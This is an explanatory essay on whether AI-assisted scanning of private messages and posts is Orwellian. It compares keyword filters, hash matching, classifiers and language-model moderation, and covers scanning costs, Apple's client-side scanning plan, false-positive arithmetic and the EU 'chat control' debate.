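# Is AI-assisted monitoring of speech and conduct Orwellian? Automated content scanning by governments and firms

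## What "Orwellian" means and what monitoring must do to deserve the name

Content scanning uses software to search text, images, audio or video for a given kind of material. Email providers use it to catch spam, and social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules. Governments, employers, schools and the companies behind AI chatbots use it too. Flagged material may go to a human reviewer, who can delete it, punish the person who wrote it or call the police. Supporters say scanning protects children from abuse and prevents violence, while critics often call it "Orwellian".

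In *Privacy and Power*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2001) collected examples of judges and politicians invoking Orwell against credit reports, workplace drug tests, a school district's student database and a police helicopter that flew low over a greenhouse. A word used this broadly needs a definition before anyone can test whether it fits a particular kind of monitoring (used here as a neutral term for any systematic watching of speech or conduct, regardless of who does it or why). That definition should start with Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

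### The telescreen and the Thought Police

In George Orwell's *1984* (1949), Winston Smith is a minor official living in London under the one-party state of Oceania. The telescreen on his wall receives and transmits at the same time, and he can dim it but not shut it off. It picks up any sound above a very low whisper and shows him to the Thought Police whenever he is in front of it. They can plug in to his wire when they like, and he doesn't know how often they do, so he lives "in the assumption that every sound you made was overheard".

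The telescreen is only one means of surveillance in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Children inform on their parents, and officials openly inspect all letters in transit. The few people who still write send printed postcards and strike out the phrases that don't apply.

The Party watches people to find forbidden thoughts. Winston starts a diary, which breaks no law, because Oceania has no laws. He still expects death or twenty-five years in a labour camp if the police find it. His offence is thoughtcrime, which he had committed before he picked up the pen. The police arrest people at night, most of them get no trial, and officials then erase every record that they lived. O'Brien, who interrogates Winston, tells him that the Party has no interest in the overt act: "the thought is all we care about". Well-trained Party members police their own minds through "crimestop", the habit of stopping short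 of any dangerous thought.

People tend to forget that the close watching in Oceania falls on Party members, and that most people there have no telescreen. The "proles", the working masses, make up about 85 per cent of the population, and the Party cares so little what they think that it puts no telescreen in nearly all their homes. A few agents of the Thought Police move among them and eliminate anyone who might become dangerous.

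(People also say "Orwellian" of official language that turns the facts upside down, as when Oceania's Ministry of Peace runs its wars. That is a separate complaint from the one about monitoring.)

### The panopticon and other neighbours

The telescreen resembles the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in 1791. Solove describes it through the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who made it famous in *Discipline and Punish*. The cells form a ring around a central tower and are lit from behind, so a guard in the tower can see every inmate without being seen. Prisoners never know when someone is watching, so they behave as if someone always is, even when the tower is empty. In Foucault's words, surveillance becomes "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action".

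Foucault thought the technique would work on patients, workers and schoolboys as well as convicts. A panopticon can enforce any rule, including a sensible one, which distinguishes it from the surveillance in Orwell's novel. A factory that makes its workers feel watched so that they keep their hands out of the machinery is using Bentham's method for a purpose unrelated to their politics. Unlike Winston, the prisoner in a panopticon also knows what the rules are.

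Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population without suspicion of anyone in particular, and it does not have to cover what people say. *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (Solove, 2007) recounts a 2006 *USA Today* report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained customer records from several large phone companies and was searching them for potential terrorists. A list of the numbers a person dialled can reveal a good deal about them, but it does not include what they said on the calls.

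Censorship means stopping people from saying something or others from hearing it, and it can happen without surveillance. Winston's job in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, is to falsify old records. Content moderation is the work a platform does to enforce its rules on what users post. It involves monitoring, and it usually ends in a deleted post or a closed account rather than an arrest.

### Was it the wrong book all along?

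Solove thinks people who invoke Orwell when they talk about databases should instead invoke Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. In that novel, officials come to Joseph K.'s rooms one morning, tell him he is under arrest, cannot tell him why, and leave. A court has a file on him that he may not see. He spends the rest of the book trying to find out the charge. He never discovers the court's purpose, if it has one, and at the end two officials seize and execute him.

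Solove based his case on what databases held in 2001 and how companies used them. Marketers studied and exploited people's individuality to sell them things, whereas Big Brother would have crushed it. Most of the records were mundane details, such as addresses, hobbies and marital status, that few people would change their behaviour to hide. Machines also did most of the watching, and Solove wrote that an insect on the wall invades nobody's privacy. To him, automated watching removed the worst part of Orwell's nightmare, which is another person's judgement.

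Solove thought records like these were harmful even if they didn't expose or inhibit anyone. Organisations used them to decide who got a loan, a job or a licence, and the people affected had no say. A file might show an arrest for disorderly conduct but omit that it happened at a protest in the 1960s, making the protester look just like a vandal. He attributed the harm to "a web of thoughtless decisions made by low-level bureaucrats" rather than to a tyrant.

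The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed. In *Metaphors of Surveillance*, Schneier (2014) thought it sad that Orwell's novel was the only literary metaphor in a study of how people describe surveillance. Others were less convinced. At Princeton, the computer scientist Edward Felten told The Daily Princetonian (2001) that neither Orwell's novel nor Kafka's *The Trial* was a perfect analogy, and Stanley Corngold, who taught courses on Kafka, could not see a parallel between internet privacy and the events of *The Trial*.

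Solove's argument only partly applies to content scanning. He had in mind records produced by shopping, whereas scanning covers what people write to one another, which they are much more likely to mind a stranger seeing. He was also reassured by the absence of human judgement, but a human reviewer may read a flagged message and judge it. Solove himself allowed that the comparison with Orwell might suit police monitoring of citizens, and by 2007 he was calling the NSA's programmes both Orwellian and Kafkaesque.

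His main point still holds. A system can badly hurt people whose opinions it was never built to find, and the remedy for that differs from the remedy for tyranny. That remedy is disputed. According to Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, also a law professor, most privacy laws respond to the powerlessness that Kafka portrayed by giving individuals control over their data (Solove and Hartzog, 2024). In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove summarises their conclusion that empowering the individual isn't the answer, especially now that artificial intelligence does so much of the processing.

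### The charge in seven conditions

The case for calling content scanning Orwellian is that a monitoring system deserves the name if it treats people as the Party treats Winston, and that content scanning does so. That treatment, adjusted to fit how critics now use the word, amounts to seven conditions.

1. **Coverage of nearly everyone.** The system takes in almost the whole population, private speech included.
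2. **Reading of content.** It takes in what people say, beyond the bare fact that they were in touch.
3. **State power.** A government runs it, orders it or acts on what it finds.
4. **Aim at opinion.** It looks for dissent or disapproved beliefs.
5. **No exit.** People cannot refuse it without giving up something they need.
6. **Self-censorship.** People hold back lawful speech because they fear being watched, which lawyers call a chilling effect.
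7. **No recourse.** People cannot learn that the system has singled them out, or cannot contest it.

Two of these conditions are in tension. A programme that stays entirely secret cannot scare anyone into silence, because nobody knows to fear it. Orwell avoids this problem by letting everybody in Oceania know about the telescreens but not when the police are watching or what they have noted down. So the seventh condition is best read as a question of whether an individual can find out that someone flagged her, learn why, and get a mistake corrected.

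Two invented cases show how the conditions work. In the first, an email company runs an ordinary spam filter on every message its hundreds of millions of users receive. In the second, a secret police bureau in a country of ten million people steams open the letters of two thousand suspected dissidents.

| Condition | Spam filter | Secret police bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of nearly everyone | Met, private mail included | Not met: one person in 5,000 |
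| Reading of content | By software only | Met |
| State power | Not met | Met |
| Aim at opinion | Not met | Met |
| No exit | Recipients can switch it off, senders cannot | Met |
| Self-censorship | Hardly at all | Met once rumours spread |
| No recourse | Recipients can look in the junk folder, senders seldom find out | Met |

Almost everyone would call the bureau Orwellian and the filter a convenience, although the filter scans far more private mail, so the amount of material monitored tells us very little on its own about whether monitoring is Orwellian.

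A ministry could order the email company to add a list of political slogans to the filter, block any message that contains one and pass on the sender's name. The software and coverage would be the same, but the filter would now target opinions with state power behind it, and the sender would have no recourse. The bureau could instead open letters only with a judge's warrant, only in kidnapping cases, and tell the people concerned once the case is over. Officers would still read private mail with the full force of the state, but this would be ordinary police work, which people debate in terms of warrants and safeguards.

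### Must a system meet all seven?

If monitoring must meet every condition to count as Orwellian, then Oceania's doesn't count, because most of the proles have no telescreens and the first condition isn't met. A definition that strict can't be right, since Oceania is where the word comes from.

Solove had the same problem defining "privacy". Defining it as the right to be let alone would make a shove in the street a privacy violation, and defining it as intimacy would leave out a person's Social Security number. He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the instances of some concepts share no single feature but have overlapping similarities, like the faces in a family. "Orwellian" seems to be a concept of this kind. Most of the conditions are also matters of degree, since monitoring can cover more or less of the population and can be easier or harder to leave.

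A cluster of conditions lets a critic pick whichever ones suit the case. A tax office meets three of the seven, since it covers nearly everyone, wields state power and permits no exit, but calling it Orwellian would be silly. The conditions therefore cannot all count equally. The aim at opinion has the best claim to being essential, because without it the Thought Police would be ordinary police. The need for state power is more open to dispute. Solove found many writers who had already extended Orwell to private companies, which they called "Little Brothers", and the sociologist David Lyon thought Orwell never guessed how much social control a decentralised consumer economy might exert. Although a company cannot imprison anyone, it can pass a name to someone who can.

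Anyone who uses the word this way should say which conditions a system meets and how fully. A system can be bad even if it scores low on them, like the court that prosecutes Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, and there may be a good enough reason for one that meets several.

### "Nothing to hide"

Many people would not be troubled by anything on the list, because they have done nothing wrong and don't mind if the government looks. Solove asked his blog readers how they would answer this argument and got many replies, such as "So do you have curtains?" He thinks the witty replies defeat only the weakest version of the argument, in which a person is just stating her own preferences.

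The strong version of the argument holds that the programme shows particular pieces of information to only a few officials, or perhaps only to computers. This hardly threatens law-abiding people, and those it does threaten have no right to hide what they are doing. Since preventing a terrorist attack matters enormously, security outweighs the small loss of privacy. The same reasoning, applied to child abuse instead of terrorism, makes a serious case for scanning private messages. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, supplied the premise about computers. He argued that a machine's sifting cannot invade privacy because the machine is not sentient, and that it keeps intelligence officers from seeing most private data.

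Solove's main objection to the "nothing to hide" argument, in *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* (2011), is that it treats privacy as a way to hide bad things and so overlooks harms to people who have nothing bad to hide. He gives the example of a novelist who buys several books on making methamphetamine because one of his characters makes it. The purchase records show the books but not the novel. Someone else buys a book about cancer and then a wig, which mean little separately but together reveal an illness. Officials can also keep data they collected for one purpose and use it for another, which critics of monitoring call function creep. And when software predicts what a person will do, she has to refute something that hasn't happened.

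Some of these replies are better than others. Solove concedes that combining scraps of data does little harm to someone who truly has nothing to hide, and that concrete evidence of people being deterred from speaking is hard to find. The novelist is the stronger example because the system catches him even though he is innocent. How much he should worry depends on how often such errors happen, which people can measure.

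The replies also don't show that the harms exceed the benefits. Solove distinguishes between denying that a programme creates a privacy problem and admitting the problem but arguing that the gains are worth it. His criticism applies to the first defence. A defender of scanning for child abuse can use the second, and has an advantage because the victims of abuse are easy to picture. The law professor Ann Bartow complained that Solove's catalogue of privacy harms did not have "enough dead bodies". He answered that privacy is mostly lost gradually, as clean air is lost through many small acts of pollution, and that people who wait for a disaster will miss the loss.

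Orwell's novel also contains an answer to the "nothing to hide" argument, which makes sense only if people can know what counts as wrong. Winston can't, because the Party never writes down most of the beliefs it requires and expects its members to have the right instincts. An innocent person can say "nothing to hide" with some confidence when software looks for one fixed and public category, such as copies of known images of child sexual abuse. If those in power can add to what the software looks for, she can say it only about what is on the list today.

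## How machines scan speech, and whether that counts as reading it

Scanning techniques differ in how easily those in power can add new things to look for. To find copies of a picture, they need the picture, but to find an opinion with a language model, they only need to describe it in a sentence. The techniques also differ in how much of a message they process, which matters for the first two conditions of the Orwellian charge, that monitoring covers nearly everyone and that it reads what they say.

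### Keyword lists

A keyword filter searches a text for listed words or phrases and returns every match. Checking a message this way costs almost nothing. Because the filter catches only what is on the list, it misses misspellings and code words, and it can't distinguish a threat from a joke or a news report about a threat. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) calls keyword-based censorship, as practised in China, coarse and easy to bypass.

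Crude filters also flag the wrong people. In *Computers vs. Humans*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jay Stanley (2012) imagined a man who says sarcastically that "globalization really sucks", but who speaks warmly of free-trade agreements and sits on the board of an international bank. A crude filter would label him an anti-globalisation activist.

### Hash matching

Hash matching looks for copies of files that somebody has already identified as illegal. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called its digital fingerprint, and the service checks whether that fingerprint matches any on a list of fingerprints of known illegal files.

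A cryptographic hash such as MD5 gives a file a fingerprint that changes completely if the file changes at all. The MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 9e107d9d, and adding a full stop changes the beginning to e4d909c2. Two files with the same hash are therefore identical, barring deliberate forgery. But cropping a picture or saving it at a lower quality also changes its hash, so a scanner that relies on MD5 will miss the altered copy.

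Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, summarise how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. A simplified version would shrink a photo to a grid of sixteen squares and write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The original photo might give 1100 1100 0011 0011. A blurry copy might give 1100 1100 0011 0111, because blurring moved one square from just below the average brightness to just above it. An unrelated photo might give 1010 0110 1001 0101. The copy differs from the original in one position, and the unrelated photo differs in eight. If hashes that differ in two or fewer positions count as a match, the copy matches the original and the unrelated photo does not.

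A higher threshold makes chance matches more common. If these fingerprints were random, a threshold of two differing bits would match one unrelated photo in about 480, while a threshold of four would match one in 26. Real systems use much longer fingerprints to make chance matches rare. A PDQ fingerprint has 256 bits, and Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ.

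Hash matching cannot find a new picture or anything a person says in words, but it reveals very little about most of what it checks. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified a little over 26,000 of them as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Each comparison takes a tiny fraction of a second of ordinary computing, so a company can make billions of them.

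The weakness of matching files against a list of fingerprints is that nobody can tell from a fingerprint which picture produced it. A photo of a banned demonstration would look no different on the list from a photo of a crime, so people whose files are scanned have to trust whoever compiled the list.

### Classifiers

A classifier can find material that nobody has catalogued. Developers collect thousands of examples, label each one as inside or outside the category, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The model then takes a new picture or message and returns a score. A conversation that resembles grooming (an adult contacting a child in order to sexually abuse them) might score 0.83. It goes to a human reviewer if the company has set its threshold at 0.8, but not if the threshold is 0.9. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but also misses more abusers.

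The European Commission says text tools of this kind detect patterns that point to grooming "without being able to deduce the substance of the content". Such a tool can't report what two people talked about, but whether one is grooming the other is surely part of the substance, and probably the part the groomer most wants to hide.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier is never given the written policy its labellers followed and has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. Changing the rule requires retraining the classifier, often on new examples.

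### Language models with a written policy

A large language model can apply a written rule directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy written in ordinary prose and the material to judge, which can be one message or a whole chat. It returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a video-game forum could use it to find posts about cheating. A forum that wanted to find posts criticising its owners would only have to edit the policy.

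These models can also pick up on tone. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models, nearly all of them cheap, on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. Half were sarcastic posts that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misread. The best models identified all 500 of these, while one small enough to run on a home computer identified 4 per cent. One post praised a study's "exceptional" robustness, which held "provided participant 12 remains in the sample", and only 12 of the 59 models recognised this as mockery. The test used only clear cases, though, because Haman kept only the posts on which three stronger models agreed.

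Language models still make some of the mistakes that keyword filters make. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, tested six models on 1,500 social media videos, and two of the models mistook a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", for drug content. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model reasoning from the policy. According to its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right on only 46.3 per cent of items when applying several policies at once.

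Reasoning is also slow, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with its internal version of the tool to pick out material worth a closer look. Safety reasoning still took up to 16 per cent of all computing in some of its launches.

### What a scan costs

Small classifiers cost almost nothing to run. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation tools, timed one at two milliseconds per prompt on a chip that rents for $1.50 an hour, or less than a millionth of a dollar per prompt. Language models cost more. In *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a study of messages stored on the Ethereum blockchain, judging a 1,000-byte message cost from $0.000035 to $0.0045, depending on the model.

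Prices fell further in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by roughly 80 per cent, to 20 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI has since listed the newer GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents. Video is also getting cheaper to scan. In *What Does the Model See?* (2026), an open model analysed 1,000 news videos using about $1.20 of rented computing.

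The table converts these results to a cost per million items. The two GPT-6 rows apply OpenAI's prices to Haman's posts, which averaged about 295 input tokens and 5 output tokens. The studies used different material, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Material | Scanner | Source | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Small classifier, 2026 | *BELLS-O* | $0.83 |
| Social media posts | Ten best cheap language models, 2025 | Haman | $24 to $102 |
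| Social media posts | GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | OpenAI | $32 |
| Social media posts | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | $3,200 |
| News videos | Open language model, 2026 | *What Does the Model See?* | $1,200 |
| First minute of social media videos | Six language models, 2025 | Levi and colleagues | $17,000 to $306,000 |
| First minute of social media videos | Human reviewers, 2025 | Levi and colleagues | $649,000 |

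The human reviewers were more accurate than any of the models. The strongest models are still too slow and expensive for some uses, but *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, concludes that cheaper models can handle most routine traffic.

### Spying without the spies

Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying with the example of a private detective. A detective hired to put a woman under surveillance would report where she went, whom she talked to and what she bought, while one hired to spy on her would bug her home and report what she said. The internet made surveillance of whole populations cheap because phones and credit cards record the data anyway, but spying remained expensive because a person still had to listen to the conversations.

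In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), Schneier first argued that AI would remove this limit. *AI and Spying* lists questions an agency could ask about an archive of everyone's conversations, such as who is planning to attend a political protest. By July 2026, he and Jon Penney were writing in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* that work that once needed human analysts was already automated.

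East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, steamed open letters and employed people to read them, which limited how much mail they could check. According to *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller, 2009), they checked all the mail coming in from the West but could not get through all the mail going out.

If everyone in a country of ten million wrote 100 short messages a day, labelling them all at GPT-6 Luna's prices would cost about $12 million a year, or $1.17 per person. If the model flagged one message in a thousand, officers would have a million to check each day. At a minute each, this would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. A determined government could staff an office that large. Schneier therefore seems to be right that cost no longer prevents a state from reading everyone's messages, although the state would still have to obtain them.

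### On the server or on the phone

Scanning requires a readable copy of the message. Companies usually have one on their servers, because most emails, social media posts and chatbot conversations reach them in readable form. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles the message with a key that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold. The company then cannot read the message on its server, and the fingerprint of a scrambled photo will not match any on a list.

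A company that wants to scan such messages can give up the encryption or use client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encryption or after decryption. It could also rely on users' reports or on patterns in who contacts whom instead of the content, but the European Commission notes that providers don't consider such patterns effective for detecting CSAM.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to scan photos on the iPhone itself. The phone would have scanned only photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, by computing a perceptual hash of each one and comparing it with hashes of known CSAM. Cryptography would have hidden each result from both Apple and the phone's owner until an account reached about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then have reviewed low-resolution copies of the matching photos and reported confirmed cases to the National Center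 for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

In one respect this was more private than scanning on a server, because Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list. Apple said it would refuse and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hash function from the iPhone's software and made two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple answered that the extracted function was not the final version.

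Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, on the day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In 2023 it adopted its critics' argument, telling a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen security researchers including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Schneier, argues against client-side scanning. The researchers objected that it searches everyone's phone, whereas a warrant lets the police search one suspect's. It runs on the device where people keep things they have never sent to anyone. It also gives hackers and hostile states something new to attack, and determined abusers can switch to other software. Users would struggle to tell whether the scanner had started looking for something else.

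Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior British intelligence officials, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They saw no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations if designers dealt with the risks.

Much of the danger of scanning on phones also exists with scanning on servers. A government can order a company to add pictures to the list its servers use, and companies have been running PhotoDNA for over 15 years. But client-side scanning, which runs on the phone, can cover more. It gets around end-to-end encryption, which is probably the main technical obstacle to monitoring nearly everyone's private speech, and a software change could extend it from photos on their way to iCloud to everything else on the device.

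### Posner's argument

Software might scan a billion messages, of which officers look at a million. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) thought that messages seen only by a computer have not been read, because a computer is not sentient. He was defending the NSA shortly after the public learned that it had been monitoring Americans' communications without the usual court orders. He wrote that computers did the first sifting by searching for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value.

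Posner accepted that officers would read whatever the scan selected. He thought the only valid reason to forbid this was the fear that officials would use the material to blackmail or intimidate their political enemies. He considered that danger remote because the American government leaked too much to keep such abuse secret.

Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the US Director of National Intelligence, made a similar case in *The Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* (2016). He imagined a programme that scans the contents of emails for particular addresses. If no one ever sees a message that doesn't match, he asked, "where is the actual harm?" The government, he argued, would know no more about the message's author than before.

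Whether a scan reveals anything about the people it doesn't flag depends on what it looks for. An official learns almost nothing from the fact that someone's email doesn't mention a terrorist's address, because hardly anyone's does. But if a ministry scans for praise of the president, it would want to know about the people the software never flags.

The philosopher Vincent Müller replied to Posner that a machine that understands what it analyses breaches privacy just as a human reader would, and that if it doesn't understand, a human has to complete the analysis and the breach happens then. He thought the computers of the time understood nothing, so his objection to them depended on the human's involvement. Posner can answer that a human completes the analysis only for flagged messages, so even by Müller's reasoning, someone whose messages are never flagged has lost no privacy.

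Language models make Posner's position harder to defend, because he had in mind a search for names and phone numbers. Stanley quotes another defender of computer screening, Heather Mac Donald, who wrote that "The computer has no idea what those zeros and ones represent." Philosophers can still argue about whether a language model understands what it processes. But a model that recognises mock praise, applies a policy and writes out its reasons does work that an agency once needed a human reader to do, and no person has to complete the analysis. It can also summarise a conversation, so an official can learn what someone said without opening any messages.

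Stanley thinks people fear the consequences of being overheard, not being understood. They will tell a stranger in a stuck lift things they hide from their friends, even though the stranger understands every word, because they will never see the stranger again. In his second essay for the ACLU, he points out that monitoring software could alert other computers, which would then treat the person differently without any human involvement. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* similarly argues that programs can "know something", since companies and governments act on what the programs find.

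On this view, a flag is a judgement about a person whether or not anything understood the message, which seems a better test than sentience. It also distinguishes the techniques, because a hash match compares a file with one list, while a language model with an open-ended policy can assess anything a person says. Scanning with such a model therefore meets the second condition even if no officer opens a message.

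### A scanner that never flags anything

Stanley's test has an awkward implication. Suppose a government puts a language model on every phone to read each message, write an assessment of the sender and delete the assessment at once. Because nobody ever receives an assessment, there are no consequences, so by Stanley's reasoning there should be nothing to fear, and Posner would presumably agree.

Google used a defence of this kind when its computers scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements. One executive compared worrying about it to "worrying about your dog seeing you naked". Schneier answered in his 2014 essay *Surveillance by Algorithm*. He granted that a computer would be harmless if, like a dog, it couldn't remember the details, tell anyone or be ordered by a court to hand over records. But people watched by a computer can't confirm that it keeps no copy and alerts nobody. So whether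 or not anyone looks, Schneier wrote, "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance".

The mere possibility that a system could be used for spying is not enough to make it spying. A phone's maker could turn it into a listening device with a software update, but few people would say that every phone is already spying on its owner. It matters how small a change would be needed, who could order it, and whether outsiders would notice.

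Apple released a fairly harmless scanner of this sort in December 2021. When parents switch it on, software on a child's iPhone checks pictures in the Messages app for nudity, blurs them and warns the child. Apple had planned to notify the parents of younger children but removed that feature before the release, so the result never leaves the phone. The government's silent scanner would be much closer to reporting people. It has already produced an assessment of everyone, and changing one instruction would send those assessments to the police. People who knew about it would have good reason to watch what they wrote, because they couldn't tell when the change had been made.

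## False alarms: how many there are and whom they hit

Scanning software can flag people who have done nothing wrong. How often it does so depends on how accurate it is and how rare its target is, and rarity matters more than most people expect.

### Why rare material causes so many false alarms

Suppose that 10 photos out of 10,000 are CSAM and that a scanner catches 9 of them. Its recall, the share of CSAM it catches, is 90 per cent. If its false positive rate, the share of innocent photos it flags, is only 1 per cent, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,990 photos. Of the roughly 109 photos flagged, 9 are CSAM, so the scanner's precision, the share of flagged photos that are CSAM, is about 8 per cent.

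The same sum works for any scanner. If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the prevalence (the share of all items that really are CSAM), then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that the scanner flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share it flags by mistake. When p is very small, precision is low unless f is even smaller.

In 2024 Microsoft found about 26,000 CSAM items among the 9.6 billion it processed, or 0.00027 per cent. The table uses that figure as the prevalence, p, and compares two scanners, each with an assumed recall of 90 per cent.

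| Scanner | False positive rate | CSAM found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching, at the rate estimated for PhotoDNA | 1 in 50 billion | 23,400 | 0.2 | Over 99.99% |
| Classifier, at an assumed rate | 0.1% | 23,400 | 9.6 million | 0.24% |

The first scanner would flag one innocent item about every five years, while the second would flag about 410 innocent items for each actual piece of CSAM. Microsoft surely missed some CSAM, since hash matching can't find new pictures, but even if the true amount were ten times higher, only 2.4 per cent of the classifier's flags would be correct.

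Defenders say that scanning almost never accuses innocent people, and critics say it would overwhelm the police with false reports. Both can be right, because the defenders are usually talking about hash matching and the critics about classifiers.

Official documents mix up these rates too. The European Commission writes that a classifier made by Thorn, an American child-protection group, can reach 99 per cent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". At 90 per cent recall, those figures can both be true only if about a tenth of the images scanned are CSAM. That share might be right for images users have already reported, but it is far too high for ordinary email. To reach 99 per cent precision on Microsoft's traffic, a classifier could flag no more than one innocent item in about 41 million.

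Accuracy is an even worse guide to false alarms. The Commission cites research in which software for detecting grooming was 92 per cent accurate, meaning it classified 92 per cent of conversations correctly. If one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, software that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate.

### What companies report

Under a temporary EU law that lets companies scan private messages for child abuse, the companies have to report how often their tools are wrong. Three of them gave the Commission error ratios that look comparable:

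| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What it counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Removed items and account penalties that it later reversed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Suspected grooming on which moderators took no action |

LinkedIn reported a rate of 0 per cent, which it got by dividing zero reversals by zero appeals. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

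None of these figures is a false positive rate as the formula defines it, because each company divided its errors by the items it flagged or acted on, not by all the innocent items it scanned. The ratios also measure different things. Meta's counts only errors that people appealed successfully, so if someone gives up, the decision counts as correct. Google had people check what its software flagged, which is a better test, but only for hash matching, the easiest job. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, may well have reported its errors most honestly. Its ratio is the worst, but it was looking for grooming and new CSAM, which are much harder to recognise.

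Google's ratio comes from 10 errors among 1,834 flagged items. If Google's tool is as accurate as PhotoDNA is supposed to be, with one false match in 50 billion items, chance alone can hardly explain these errors, because ten would require 500 billion items. More likely, the list contained some pictures that Google's reviewers did not consider CSAM, and the software would have correctly matched pictures to entries that should not have been there. Companies evidently know about this risk, since Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn all told the Commission that analysts check the fingerprints or the matches they produce.

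Yubo's figure also gives the critics a reason to reconsider. Moderators confirmed 87 per cent of the cases that its software flagged in real conversations, far more than the 0.24 per cent in the worked example. But Yubo may have more grooming to find than Microsoft has CSAM, or it may have set its threshold so high that the software flags only the most blatant cases. The 87 per cent therefore means little without the recall, the share of all grooming cases that the software catches.

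OpenAI published more than most when it released a classifier for new and AI-generated CSAM in November 2026. It estimated that, on pictures uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising precision from 10 to 19 per cent. But the estimate doesn't give the actual precision, which could equally have risen from 1 to 2 per cent.

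Three companies that tried the classifier early reported similar-sounding results that measure different things. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM (precision). SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90 per cent of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children (recall). At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban; the other three may have been false alarms or may have deserved a milder response.

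OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and where it fails. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software and was OpenAI's partner for the launch, calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier and notes that it explains why precision on a test set can look very different on real traffic. The main reason, as the formula shows, is that developers fill a test set with a far higher share of CSAM than any ordinary service carries.

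These differences matter because classifiers now produce most of the flags in at least one widely used product. Thorn reports that in 2025 its Safer software flagged more than 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM and matched nearly 1.5 million to known material. If 99 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct, about 38,000 of the 3.8 million would be false alarms, but if only 72 per cent were correct, as fal's reviewers found for OpenAI's classifier, more than a million would be.

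### What counts as acceptable?

In September 2025, more than 500 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter against an EU proposal to make services scan private messages, which opponents call "chat control". Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, sets out their case in *'Danger to Democracy'*. The scientists wrote that the best existing detectors would produce "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates" if used on hundreds of millions of people. They thought that no machine-learning algorithm could find unknown child sexual abuse material without making many errors, and that abusers could evade all such algorithms.

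Later that year EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from the draft but kept voluntary scanning. Heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that 18 researchers welcomed the change but objected that the draft let companies scan text and video and look for new material. They expected more false alarms, because whether a message is abusive depends on its context. Affectionate messages between relatives, close friends or teenagers can look like grooming. Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed another letter on the eve of a vote on 2 December 2026.

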